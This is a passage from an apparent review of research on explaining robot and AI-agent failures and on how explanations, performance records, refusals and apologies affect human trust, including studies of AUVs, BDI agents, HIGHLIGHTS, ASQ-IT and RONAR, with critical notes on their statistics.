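Twenty-one people who worked with AUV software took part, seven for each version. They watched three mission videos and, after each one, rated on a seven-point scale how much the explanations had increased their understanding of how AUVs work and of what the AUVs in the video were doing. They rated their trust at the end.

| Version | Increase in understanding | Worth reading | Trust |
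|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 5.31 | 5.76 | 77% |
| High soundness, low completeness | 5.00 | 5.62 | 68% |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 5.86 | 6.24 | 72% |

Explanations that briefly gave all the reasons received the best ratings of understanding. Trust was highest with the most detailed explanations, but this could be due to chance, since only the differences in understanding were significant.

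In one video, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. The system appeared inconsistent to operators who had read only one reason, whereas the others had already seen the new reason on the list. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think this may explain why operators trusted the single-reason version less. The same problem could arise when a system explains a failure. If a household robot can't determine whether a carton is hidden or missing, it should probably mention both possibilities.

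The evidence that brief reasons are better is weaker than it looks from the p-values. For the combined rating of understanding, the researchers report χ² = 17.8 from a Kruskal-Wallis test. With one score from each of 21 people, a value this high would require the three groups' scores to barely overlap. But the group averages differ by less than a point, and each standard deviation is about a point. The researchers may have counted each person's ratings of the three videos as separate cases, which would inflate the sample size.

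The ratings also don't show whether the experts had an accurate mental model, because they didn't have to diagnose anything. Before the experiment, they had rated their understanding of AUVs at more than 6 out of 7. Extra detail may have scored poorly because they already knew it.

Kulesza and colleagues had found the opposite with lay people. They gave 17 users of a music recommender written explanations of its choices and asked them why it had picked each song. Each person's score depended on how many correct and incorrect things they said about the system. People given the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores. Most people given explanations of medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom, though the researchers had expected those explanations to work best.

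Expertise may explain the difference between the two studies, as Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest. But low soundness also meant different things in the two studies. The AUV operators read reasons that were true but general. Some of the music listeners read about a single rule based on one feature, such as loudness, when the recommender actually combined 100 decision trees. That group included the three people who trusted their explanations least, and one of them couldn't understand why the system kept returning to loudness. The studies also measured understanding differently. Both found that leaving out reasons can hurt, but comparing them can't show that experts need less detail than lay people.

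### Answering "Why this and not that?"

People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. A *contrastive* explanation answers this by addressing the alternative, called the *foil*. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) developed a method for producing such explanations and tested whether people preferred them.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions using its *beliefs* about its situation, its *desires* (goals) and its *intentions* (the plans it has committed to). The dishwasher robot in Wang and colleagues' study was a BDI agent. Programmers can arrange the goals and actions in a tree, where a goal branches either into steps the agent must complete or into options it can choose between. Winikoff's explanations draw on the agent's beliefs, its desires and its preferences between options.

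His example is an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" keeps two of them:

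| Part of the full answer | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own card | Yes | This made the chosen action possible |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |
| Its goal is to get kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card is available | No | This is true of both options |
| Ann, the colleague with the coffee, is not in her office | No | This rules out office coffee, not the other card |
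| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This rules out the shop, not the other card |

The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the action and the foil separate, and drops the goals, conditions and preferences that belong only to earlier choices. How much it drops therefore depends on the foil. If someone asked why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the paths would separate at the first choice, and all six parts would remain. If the person doesn't name a foil, the method keeps anything relevant to at least one possible foil.

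Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for their actions. When the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed about the same, however long the full one was.

### When the shorter answer left out the cause

Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people recruited through Prolific. They read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. Four of the six scenarios produced a clear preference:

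| Action | Contrastive explanation, reworded | A fact it left out | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | The robot had not collected them yet | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make pancake mix | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready | Full |
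| The drone flew towards a charging station | It did this instead of charging because it was not at the station | Its battery was low | Full |

The missing facts were fairly obvious in the first two scenarios, but in the other two they gave the reason for acting at all. Winikoff suggests that the pancake explanation used the wrong foil. It addressed why the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air, but people may have been wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment.

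The drone example matters more for explaining failures, because the method removed the task context. Someone who wants to know why a drone has abandoned its job needs to hear about the battery. Winikoff recommends matching the foil to the alternative the user has in mind, for instance by letting the user name it. That would help people who can think of one, but someone facing an unexpected breakdown may only be able to ask what went wrong.

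People given contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more than people given full ones. The difference was between a third and two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. The exact figures are unclear because the paper swaps the full-explanation medians for the two systems between one passage and another. The contrastive group also felt they understood the system better in the hand-mixing scenario (p = 0.041), but this was the only such result in six tests and could easily be chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

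Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation, but those who read it were less inclined to believe that the system had done the right thing than those who read nothing (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). The system had acted correctly in both scenarios, so choosing the explanation people preferred would have increased doubt about correct actions.

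Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The wording may also have contributed in the charging scenario. Participants had just read that the drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, but the full explanation included the statement that it had received no new requests. Some may have thought the drone had lost track of the earlier request. The contrastive group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in either scenario, so the shorter answers may simply have avoided the harm caused by the full explanations.

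### Choosing clips of an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually lack the readable tree of goals and conditions that a BDI agent has. Researchers can instead show people an agent's action history in video clips, but viewers have to work out the causes of the actions themselves.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed selecting clips around the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They define the importance of a situation *s* as:

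I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in that situation. If a car is close behind a stopped vehicle and the estimates are 10 for braking and 0 for accelerating, the importance is 10. On an empty road, the estimates might be 10 and 9, giving an importance of 1. The software keeps the most important moments and adds some of what happened before and after each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids filling the summary with similar clips. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard for comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which tests written summaries of agents' behaviour.

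Amir and Amir ran two experiments, with 40 and 48 people, in which participants picked the better of two Pac-Man agents. People chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. The opening clips could be misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early. In the second experiment, people who chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips were no more confident in their choices. The researchers suggest that viewers don't account for what a summary omits because they don't know what was left out.

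*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose the clips themselves. Someone studying a simulated car on a highway uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, they might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The software translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recordings for matches.

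Lay people could use this system, although some found the conditions confusing. In a test, 40 participants matched requests to clips and descriptions. They did better than chance on all six multiple-choice questions, and about 90% of their answers were correct on four of them.

### Looking for the event that caused the fault

A second experiment compared how well ASQ-IT and the more varied version of HIGHLIGHTS helped people find what triggered a fault. The simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI watched two clips of the fault and proposed causes, then used one of the two systems to check them. Naming the exact trigger alone scored 3 points, naming it among several guesses scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1.

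| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The scores moved in opposite directions, partly because of the scoring. People had to choose a single final answer, so they could no longer score 2. Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had started with a 2, compared with one of the eight in the ASQ-IT group. The HIGHLIGHTS group had also made better first guesses, so it had less room to improve.

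Participants' comments about the clips are more useful. HIGHLIGHTS users wanted to see more of the events that led up to key moments. The software tended to choose situations close to crashes, and the clips did not always include the trigger. A viewer could watch the car swerve into another vehicle without seeing it enter lane 2. HIGHLIGHTS includes a fixed amount of earlier footage, which can miss a cause that occurred further back. ASQ-IT users could request clips that started with the suspected trigger and see whether the fault followed. They could also look for cases without the trigger.

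Showing more of the lead-up might have helped the HIGHLIGHTS group, but the experiment did not test longer clips. ASQ-IT users could also choose which situations to see, and their advantage may have come from that choice. They watched fewer clips on average, so the advantage did not come from watching more.

Participants rated their confidence before and after checking. Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence for good reasons. Two became more confident after they found the trigger, and four became less confident because they had to revise their ideas or realised they hadn't found the exact answer. One of the other two became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

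The researchers judged that four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users also adjusted their confidence appropriately. Three of them became less confident because they couldn't find the clips they needed to test their ideas. Unlike the people who read history-only messages in the inspection study, they noticed that something was missing, perhaps because they had a specific idea to test. But doubt also led three of the five to abandon the correct trigger for a broader answer that was only partly right. The researchers treat the confidence results cautiously because the groups were small.

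### When adding history is worthwhile

Das and colleagues recommended context-and-history explanations for household robots, and trust in the inspection study was highest with such explanations. None of the experiments on underwater vehicles, BDI agents or clips compared that combination with context alone, so they can't directly refute the recommendation, but they give good reason to doubt that adding facts always improves an explanation. AUV experts gave the best ratings to reasons without much detail, and Winikoff's full explanations sometimes did worse than no explanation.

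Whether an action history helps depends partly on what the person is trying to find out. The number of past steps matters less than whether one of them explains the outcome. When someone was looking for the car's fault, the cause was an earlier event, so removing the lead-up could also remove the task context. The low battery is enough to explain why the drone is going to recharge, and a list of the places it had visited would add little.

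Expertise probably matters too. An AUV operator who reads "GPS fix" can infer its purpose, but a newcomer may need to be told. Newcomers may therefore need a fuller explanation of the cause, but not necessarily more steps. None of these studies gave the same messages to experts and lay people, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The choice of measure can also change which explanation looks best. Average trust was highest with the most detailed explanations of the underwater vehicles, while self-rated understanding was highest with the brief ones. For someone who has to fix a failed robot, finding the cause matters more than either. Only the music recommender and faulty car experiments, among those that compared ways to limit an explanation, tested what people had worked out about the system, and both were small. They give little support to a fixed rule about length. A sensible default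 is to state the cause, or the possible causes if the system is unsure, and to add earlier steps when they help explain it or when someone asks.

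## Judging a robot by its record of successes and failures

When a robot fails, its earlier steps are worth mentioning if they help explain the failure. Someone deciding whether to give the robot another task needs to know how often it succeeds. An action history covers the steps of only one task, so they need a *performance record*, meaning the outcomes of many tasks.

One action history is weak evidence of a robot's reliability, and even a record of eight successes in ten tasks gives an imprecise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the robot's true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 successes in 100 tasks, it would narrow to between 71% and 87%. The record is performance information in Lee and See's sense, and it does not help the robot's owner fix today's failure.

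The two kinds of information can overlap. For example, the robot that Thierauf and colleagues built turns its action histories into a record. But most people who work with a robot have only their memory of what it did and perhaps a few explanations of what went wrong.

### Two robots with the same success rate

A success rate also depends on which tasks the robot attempted. Suppose two robots have each tried to fetch 100 objects, some from clear tables and some from cluttered ones. The numbers are invented:

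| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on clear tables | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Successes on cluttered tables | 4 of 20 (20%) | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| All successes | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The robots have the same overall record and are equally good at clear tables, but Robot B is far better at cluttered ones. To predict how either would do in a new kitchen, the owner has to weight its success rates by the tables found there:

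expected success rate = share of clear tables × success rate on clear tables + share of cluttered tables × success rate on cluttered tables

In a kitchen where half the tables are cluttered, Robot A would succeed about 58% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) and Robot B about 86%, so the overall figure of 80% is too high for Robot A and too low for Robot B.

Explaining every failure would not solve this problem and could make it worse. If clutter caused all the failures on cluttered tables, Robot A would have sent 16 messages citing clutter and Robot B 19. An owner who read only those messages might conclude that Robot B copes worse with clutter, because robots don't usually send a message when they find a hidden carton. To judge reliability from a record, people need to know the circumstances of the successes as well as the failures.

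Circumstances can also change. If a dirty camera caused ten failures last month and someone has since cleaned it, those failures are little help in predicting how the robot will perform next week. If the gripper is wearing out, the latest failures matter more than the early successes.

### When the failures come last

People may not remember a robot's record accurately even when they have seen all of it. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, tested whether the order of successes and failures affects how people judge a robot afterwards. They showed people six videos of a Sawyer, a one-armed factory robot, collecting parts for a small table. The robot delivered all the required parts in two videos, some in two others, and none in the remaining two.

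Everyone saw the same videos, in one of three orders. After each video, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot had performed competently in it. After the last video, they played a short memory game to separate the videos from the final questions, then rated the robot's overall competence and their trust in it. The analysis covered 53 people, about 18 in each group.

| Order of the videos | Average competence rating straight after each video | Competence rating at the end | Trust at the end |
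|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: two failures, two partial successes, two successes | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Failures in the middle: success, partial success, two failures, partial success, success | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Falling: two successes, two partial successes, two failures | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

The ratings given right after each video did not differ significantly between the groups. At the end, people who had seen the failures last rated the robot as less competent than those who had seen them first (p = 0.0089) or in the middle (p = 0.0041). They also trusted it less (p = 0.027 and p = 0.032). Psychologists call this a *recency effect*. Luebbers and colleagues also looked for a *primacy effect*, an outsized influence of the first videos, but did not find one.

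Whether people were making a mistake depends on what they were judging. The competence question was about the tasks the robot had already done. People in the falling group had given those tasks an average rating of 3.61, so their final rating of 2.18 is hard to defend as a summary of what they saw. The trust scale, however, included a statement about whether the robot *will* perform its tasks successfully. A robot that starts well and then fails repeatedly may be breaking down, so someone predicting its next attempt has some reason to give the latest videos more weight.

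However, each video also involved different parts. The robot may have got worse, or it may have reached the parts it could never handle. A viewer who knew why the last two deliveries failed could have told these possibilities apart. Repeating the experiment with a context explanation after each failure could show whether the order still matters so much.

Similar results come from other kinds of automation. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a dissertation, found that people trusted an aid less and thought it less reliable the more recent its errors were. Odd behaviour may also carry too much weight. In the six studies in *Judging robot ability*, 2,660 people learned what a robot could do by playing a competitive game with it. Their direct ratings of its competence were sensitive to odd behaviour, whereas an indirect measure of their impressions detected unexpected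 behaviour only if it was moderately common.

People still seem to take the rest of the record into account. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people completed 40 trials with an automated aid whose reliability varied by group. The aid's actual reliability predicted how much they trusted it afterwards (p < 0.001), as did their general propensity to trust (p < 0.01). People therefore tended to trust more reliable aids more, although this does not show that they trusted each aid the right amount.

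Recent failures can also affect the results of experiments on explanations. In the inspection study, participants filled out the trust questionnaire right after the five failures, which may have lowered trust in every group. Luebbers and colleagues recommend asking people for ratings during a session and averaging them, or letting the session continue for a while after a failure.

Luebbers and colleagues also suggest that a robot could use the effect by scheduling risky tasks away from the beginning and end of a session, or by prolonging an interaction after a failure so that it ends more positively. If someone relies on the robot too much, it could instead make its likely failures more prominent. The first strategy seems hard to justify if the aim is calibrated trust, because it would improve people's impression of the robot without making the robot more reliable. Showing people a tally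 of outcomes for each type of task would address the memory problem more directly, though they did not test one.

### Betting on a robot after one failure

Success after a failure can restore people's faith in a robot even if nobody explains what went wrong. Violette and colleagues measured this with money. They gave each of 326 people $10 and described a task in which a robot arm had to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Participants then went through these steps:

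1. They bet $2 either on the robot or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5.
2. They watched one of 11 videos, with about 30 people assigned to each.
3. They placed a second bet, watched the robot succeed, placed a third bet, and watched it succeed again.
4. They made a final choice between the robot and the coin, this time without money at stake.

The researchers turned each choice into a score for *perceived reliability*. The score was the person's confidence, positive if they chose the robot and negative if they chose the coin, so it could range from −5 to 5.

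Five of the 11 videos ended in a failure. Another five showed the same failures, but the robot went on to complete the task before the video ended. The last showed only a success. These are the average changes in the score from the first bet to the second:

| What went wrong | Video ended with the failure | Robot then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: it pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
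| Lapse: it reached the bottle and froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: it put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: it put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: it put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing | | +1.31 |

The slip and the lapse counted most against the robot, but the evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak. The difference between the five failures was significant on its own (p = 0.034) but not after the researchers corrected for running three main tests (p = 0.068).

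The thermos result also needs care, because 42% of the people who watched that mistake thought the robot had succeeded, so they weren't forgiving a failure. The stapler is a better example of leniency. One person who saw it end up in the trash believed in the robot's abilities but was unsure it would pick the right object next time. That is a sensible reading, since the robot had shown that it could grip something and drop it in the right place. But an owner who wants to keep the stapler could be worse off with a robot that handles the wrong object smoothly than with one that can't grip it.

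### What the later successes repaired

After two further successes, 95% of all participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although it never apologised or explained itself. Even among people who had seen the slip, the average score was higher at the end than before they had watched any videos.

Violette and colleagues also conclude that a failure does no harm if the robot completes the task straight afterwards. They found no significant difference between the six videos that included a success (p = 0.54). But the average gain was only 0.23 when a slip came first, compared with 1.31 when nothing went wrong. With about 30 people per video, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

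People whose first video had ended in failure still gave the robot a lower final score, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else (p < 0.001). Some difference in confidence was reasonable even without a lasting grudge, because they had watched the robot complete two tasks out of three, while everyone else had watched it complete all three.

It is harder to say whether the recovery itself was justified, because a robot with almost any success rate could succeed in two of three attempts. One participant who had seen the marker mistake wrote, after two successes, that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", though nothing in the videos showed that anyone had fixed it. The robot might have put the marker in the mug because of a fault that appears once in every three attempts, or because of how the objects were arranged that day. The two successes show that the robot can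 do the task, but people would need to know what caused the failure to judge whether it will happen again.

The experiment could not show whether people trusted the robot too much. A person controlled the arm remotely in every video, so the robot had no success rate of its own to compare with the bets. The score also combines how often people expect the robot to succeed with how sure they are. Someone who is certain that the robot succeeds 70% of the time should bet on it over a coin and say they are very confident, which gives the same score of 5 as someone who thinks it never fails. Asking people how many of the next ten attempts would succeed would avoid this problem.

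The results show that trust can recover without an explanation. They don't show that success restores trust better than an explanation would, because no group heard one. To attribute a recovery to an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same later successes but hears no reason for the failure.

### A good reason for a bad record

An explanation can also preserve trust that a system's record doesn't justify. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, describes how Dzindolet and others studied this in 2003 with a simulated aid that judged whether a soldier was present in a scene. Participants compared their own decisions with the aid's. Some also read an explanation that the aid sometimes raised false alarms because shading from a tree can resemble a human form. Participants rated their trust in the aid after reading the instructions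 and again after working with it.

People who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, and relied more on themselves. Those who knew why it might err were more willing to trust and use it. This helps when the aid is reliable, because people who abandon it after a few errors make worse decisions without it. But Dzindolet and others found that knowing the reason raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

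This is probably because the reason explains why the errors happen but not how often. If tree shadows caused one aid to raise a false alarm in 2% of scenes and another in 30%, the same explanation would be true of both. A reader who finds it convincing may treat the errors as understandable and stop counting them.

Unlike the history-only messages in the inspection study, this explanation gave a plausible cause. People can therefore trust a robot too much even when its explanation names a cause.

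Ideally, knowing why the aid fails would make people's trust in it more specific. Someone who knows about the shadows could double-check the aid's alarms in woodland and accept them in an open field. An experiment could test whether people do this by comparing how often they follow the aid in each kind of scene. It would also help to give the failure rate along with the reason, for example by telling people that shadows cause a false alarm in about three out of ten wooded scenes. This combines the cause of a failure with a record that takes difficulty into account, as in the example of the two robots.

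### Recovering trust after a refusal

The reason a robot gives for refusing may also affect how people interpret what it does next. *When Robots Say No* followed this over a firefighting game of about 20 minutes, in which 38 participants played with a robot teammate. Some fires needed both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the player could not see. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and the other 19 that it couldn't come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. It came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

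The game repeatedly asked players how much they trusted the robot at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Robot said only that it was busy | Robot explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Last rating in the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of the lost trust that returned | 51% | 98% |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the last rating the group that had heard it trusted the robot significantly more (p = 0.026). Both groups saw the robot return and cooperate, which restored about half of the lost trust in the group given no proper reason. People who knew about the evacuation may have seen the refusal as an exception, and so taken each later act of help as normal behaviour.

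Players also completed a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and its results are less encouraging. Average trust fell from 70.59 to 64.24 in the group without an explanation and from 72.20 to 66.41 in the group with one. The researchers point out that only the first drop was significant (p = 0.047, compared with p = 0.090), but the drops are almost the same size (6.35 and 5.79 points), so the questionnaire offers no real evidence that explaining helped. Both p-values are also probably too high, because the researchers, like LeMasurier and colleagues, used a test for separate groups.

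The single question and the questionnaire may have measured different things. Players who heard the explanation rated the robot higher on integrity and on acting as part of the team after the game than before, while the other group's ratings on both fell. The explanation may have restored players' belief in the robot's commitment to the team without changing their view of its abilities. It may also have sounded more polite than "I'm busy", which is curt, so a courteous refusal without a reason would have been a better comparison.

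An apology can bring back some trust after a robot fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks, delivering bricks and counting how many were left in storage. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. On average, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. The study compared the same people before and after the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing or from answering the same questions again.

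The recovery came mostly from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence only partly recovered. People seem to have recognised to some extent that an apology is not evidence of ability. The robot had not told them why it miscounted the bricks or how often it miscounts, and they would have needed at least one of those facts to decide whether to check its next count.

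## Explanations generated from robot logs, and what wrong ones cost

To explain its miscount, the robot on the construction task would have needed a record of what it saw and did, and a way to turn that record into a sentence. Most robots can keep such a record in a *log*, a time-stamped file of sensor readings, commands and status messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to answer questions about robot logs. The paper reports that an estimated 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained software from the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework with a standard log format.

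A robot's log is too long for most people to read, and it may not record the cause of a failure. Software that explains a failure from a log has to pick out the moments that matter, put them into words and infer a cause. A mistake at any of these steps can produce an explanation that lists the robot's actions correctly but gives the wrong reason for the failure.

### How RONAR turns sensor data into a narration

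Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, built RONAR, a system that narrates a household robot's activity while it works or afterwards. It ran on GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. RONAR uses three kinds of data:

- **Environment:** colour and depth images from the robot's cameras.
- **Internal state:** the positions and movements of the robot's joints and base.
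- **Task plan:** the overall task, the order of its subgoals, and the outcome of each subgoal so far.

The plan data supply most of the action history. Evidence of the task context, such as an object in the way, has to come mainly from the other two. The system then works as follows:

1. **Aligning the data.** Cameras and joint sensors report at different rates. The software creates a frame every 0.2 seconds and fills it with the closest reading from each source.
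2. **Selecting key events.** It measures how much the camera image and the robot's position changed in each frame, and adds up the changes that are larger than average for the task. When the total reaches a threshold, that frame becomes a key event. So does any frame in which the robot moves to a new stage of its plan.
3. **Finding a clear image.** It takes the sharpest picture within a second of the key event.
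4. **Summarising.** An object detector lists nearby objects and where they are. The language model translates joint readings into plain statements, for instance that the arm is mostly retracted. A third summary covers the plan and its progress.
5. **Narrating.** The language model writes the next part of the account.

The last step has a compact form:

nₜ = LLM(Nₜ₋₁, sₜ | m)

Here nₜ is the new narration, Nₜ₋₁ is everything the system has narrated so far, sₜ is the latest summary and m is the chosen mode. *Alert* mode mentions only what needs the user's attention, *info* mode gives a short account without numbers, and *debug* mode includes all the details.

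The researchers tested the selection step on recordings of a Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot, doing four household tasks. An average run had 1,018 frames, of which the software kept 30. For 62% of the failures, at least one kept frame was within 1.5 seconds of the failure. Keeping only the frames where the plan changed stage would have caught 57%, with 12 frames per run, so the sensor readings added little. A much lower threshold kept 251 frames and still caught only 74%.

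When the images miss the moment of a failure, a later one may still show the result, such as a dropped cup on the floor, but not the cause. Suppose the gripper clips the edge of the table between two key events. The language model receives accurate descriptions of the robot holding the cup and of the cup on the floor, but nothing about the collision. It could then produce a plausible but false explanation, such as that the grip was too loose. Because each narration is also an input to the next, that error could recur throughout the rest of the account.

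RONAR's own test of failure explanations largely avoided this problem, because it gave the system the key event at which the failure happened. Human experts judged whether the explanations were reasonable and matched the known cause. The researchers report a gain of about 11% over sending the raw data straight to the language model, and 19% over a version of RONAR that used only images. Summarising the data first and using more than images both seem to have helped.

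### Finding the failure with and without narration

The more useful test for people who work with robots was a study of 24 participants, most of whom had little experience with the Stretch. They examined four recordings in which the robot failed while taking a cup to the sink. Each person saw each failure on a different display:

- the video alone
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
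- the video with the key events and the robot's current stage in the plan
- the same display with RONAR's narration

Four failures can be paired with four displays in 24 ways, and each participant got a different one, so an easy failure could not give any display an advantage.

Participants first typed the time when they thought the failure had occurred. They then saw the correct time and explained the failure in a sentence or two. Three robotics experts marked these explanations, and a supervisor with a stopwatch timed both tasks.

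Wang, Liang and colleagues write that the narrated display was the best for both accuracy and speed, but they also describe its accuracy as similar to that of the plain video, so the time saved is the more reliable finding. Sensor graphs did not make people more accurate than video alone. This is plausible because even a complete graph of wrist angles means very little to someone who has never used the robot.

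The study is evidence that the narration as a whole helped, but it can't show whether the account of earlier steps contributed anything. The display showed both the alert and info modes, and an alert may have stated the cause outright. The study also didn't measure confidence or separate the cases in which the narration was wrong. Someone who reads a fluent false account might well finish faster than someone who has to search a video.

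In a separate task, people rated samples of narration from 1 to 5 for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality. None of these criteria required the narration to be true. RONAR averaged 4.50 overall, compared with 4.13 for the language model working from raw data. The paper reports 24 participants, but one of its published averages is 1.69, which 24 whole-number ratings cannot produce. All 20 published averages would be possible with 16 participants.

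### Checking the subgoals first

RONAR's main point of comparison was REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song published in 2023. REFLECT summarises a finished run in three layers. The bottom layer describes what the sensors recorded, including sounds. The middle layer keeps the key events, and the top layer describes the scene at the end of each subgoal.

The language model starts at the top and looks for the first subgoal with the wrong result. It then reads the events leading up to it and explains the failure. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. RONAR instead adds to its account as the robot works, so it can warn of risks before anything fails.

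Wang, Liang and colleagues report that RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT and located them about equally well. They had to run REFLECT without sound because the Stretch robot had no microphone. This may have made REFLECT somewhat less accurate, since some failures, such as a pan hitting the floor out of view, are much easier to hear than to see.

The layers save the language model from having to process everything at once, but they also make it depend heavily on the subgoal check. If the robot places a mug in the sink and the object detector misses it because the tap is in front of it, the top layer will suggest that the subgoal failed. The model will then search a history of successful actions for a reason, and may generate the explanation that the robot dropped the mug on the way. Such an explanation could still describe the robot's other actions correctly, including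 its trip to the sink.

### One failed stack of cubes

In *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the robot found the cause of a failure using a *causal Bayesian network* it had learned, not a language model. This network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a table of how likely each effect is under each combination of causes.

The training data were 20,000 simulated attempts to drop one cube, five centimetres wide, onto another. The software randomly varied the drop height, the cubes' colours, and how far the upper cube was off centre in each direction. Random variation matters because it rules out a hidden factor that affects both the drop height and the outcome. The network learned that success depended on the three distances and not on the colours:

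P(success | sideways offset, forward offset, drop height)

One of the paper's examples is a cube released 1.5 cm too far to the right, with no forward offset, from a height of 5 cm. It fell off. The robot finds an explanation like this:

1. It sorts each measurement into an interval. The sideways offset is between 0.6 and 1.8 cm, the forward offset is within 0.6 cm of the centre, and the height is between 4.5 and 5.9 cm.
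2. It looks up the chance of success for that combination, which is 58%. The researchers count anything above 80% as a solution.
3. It tries changing one measurement, and moves on to combinations of changes only if that isn't enough.
4. It stops at the first solution. Here, lowering the drop to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm raises the chance of success to 91%.
5. It reports the difference between the failed attempt and the solution: the robot dropped the cube from too high.

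Centring the cube would also have worked. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that a failure often has several correct explanations, and that the one the robot gives depends on which variable it tries first. This matters to whoever has to fix the robot. If a badly calibrated arm always drops the cube 1.5 cm too far to the right, "too high" is a poor explanation to give its owner, even though a lower drop would compensate for the error.

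The model also estimates a 58% chance that an identical attempt would succeed, so the drop height made failure more likely but not certain. Something the network has no variable for, such as a jerk of the gripper, may have tipped this cube over. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* distinguishes *intervention*, predicting what will happen if the robot does something, from *counterfactuals*, working out how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. The review classes the cube-stacking network under intervention. The network can therefore support the advice to drop the next cube from lower down, but it gives weaker support to the claim that height made this one fall.

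Even the advice may not hold outside the simulator. The researchers ran 180 trials on each of two real robots and scored the match between predicted and actual success rates at 71% for one and 69% for the other, with the largest mismatches at greater heights. Real stacks began to fail at drops of about 2 or 3.5 cm, so a robot that followed its own explanation and released the cube from 4 cm might fail again.

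Still, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method is unusually easy to inspect. It only requires a record of whether each training attempt succeeded, whereas the neural network that Das and colleagues trained in 2021 required someone to label the cause of every failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not test whether their explanations helped people.

### What newer systems achieve

Most recent work uses *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text and can judge a recording directly. Developers often test them on failures from the same source as the training data, which makes the models look better than they are.

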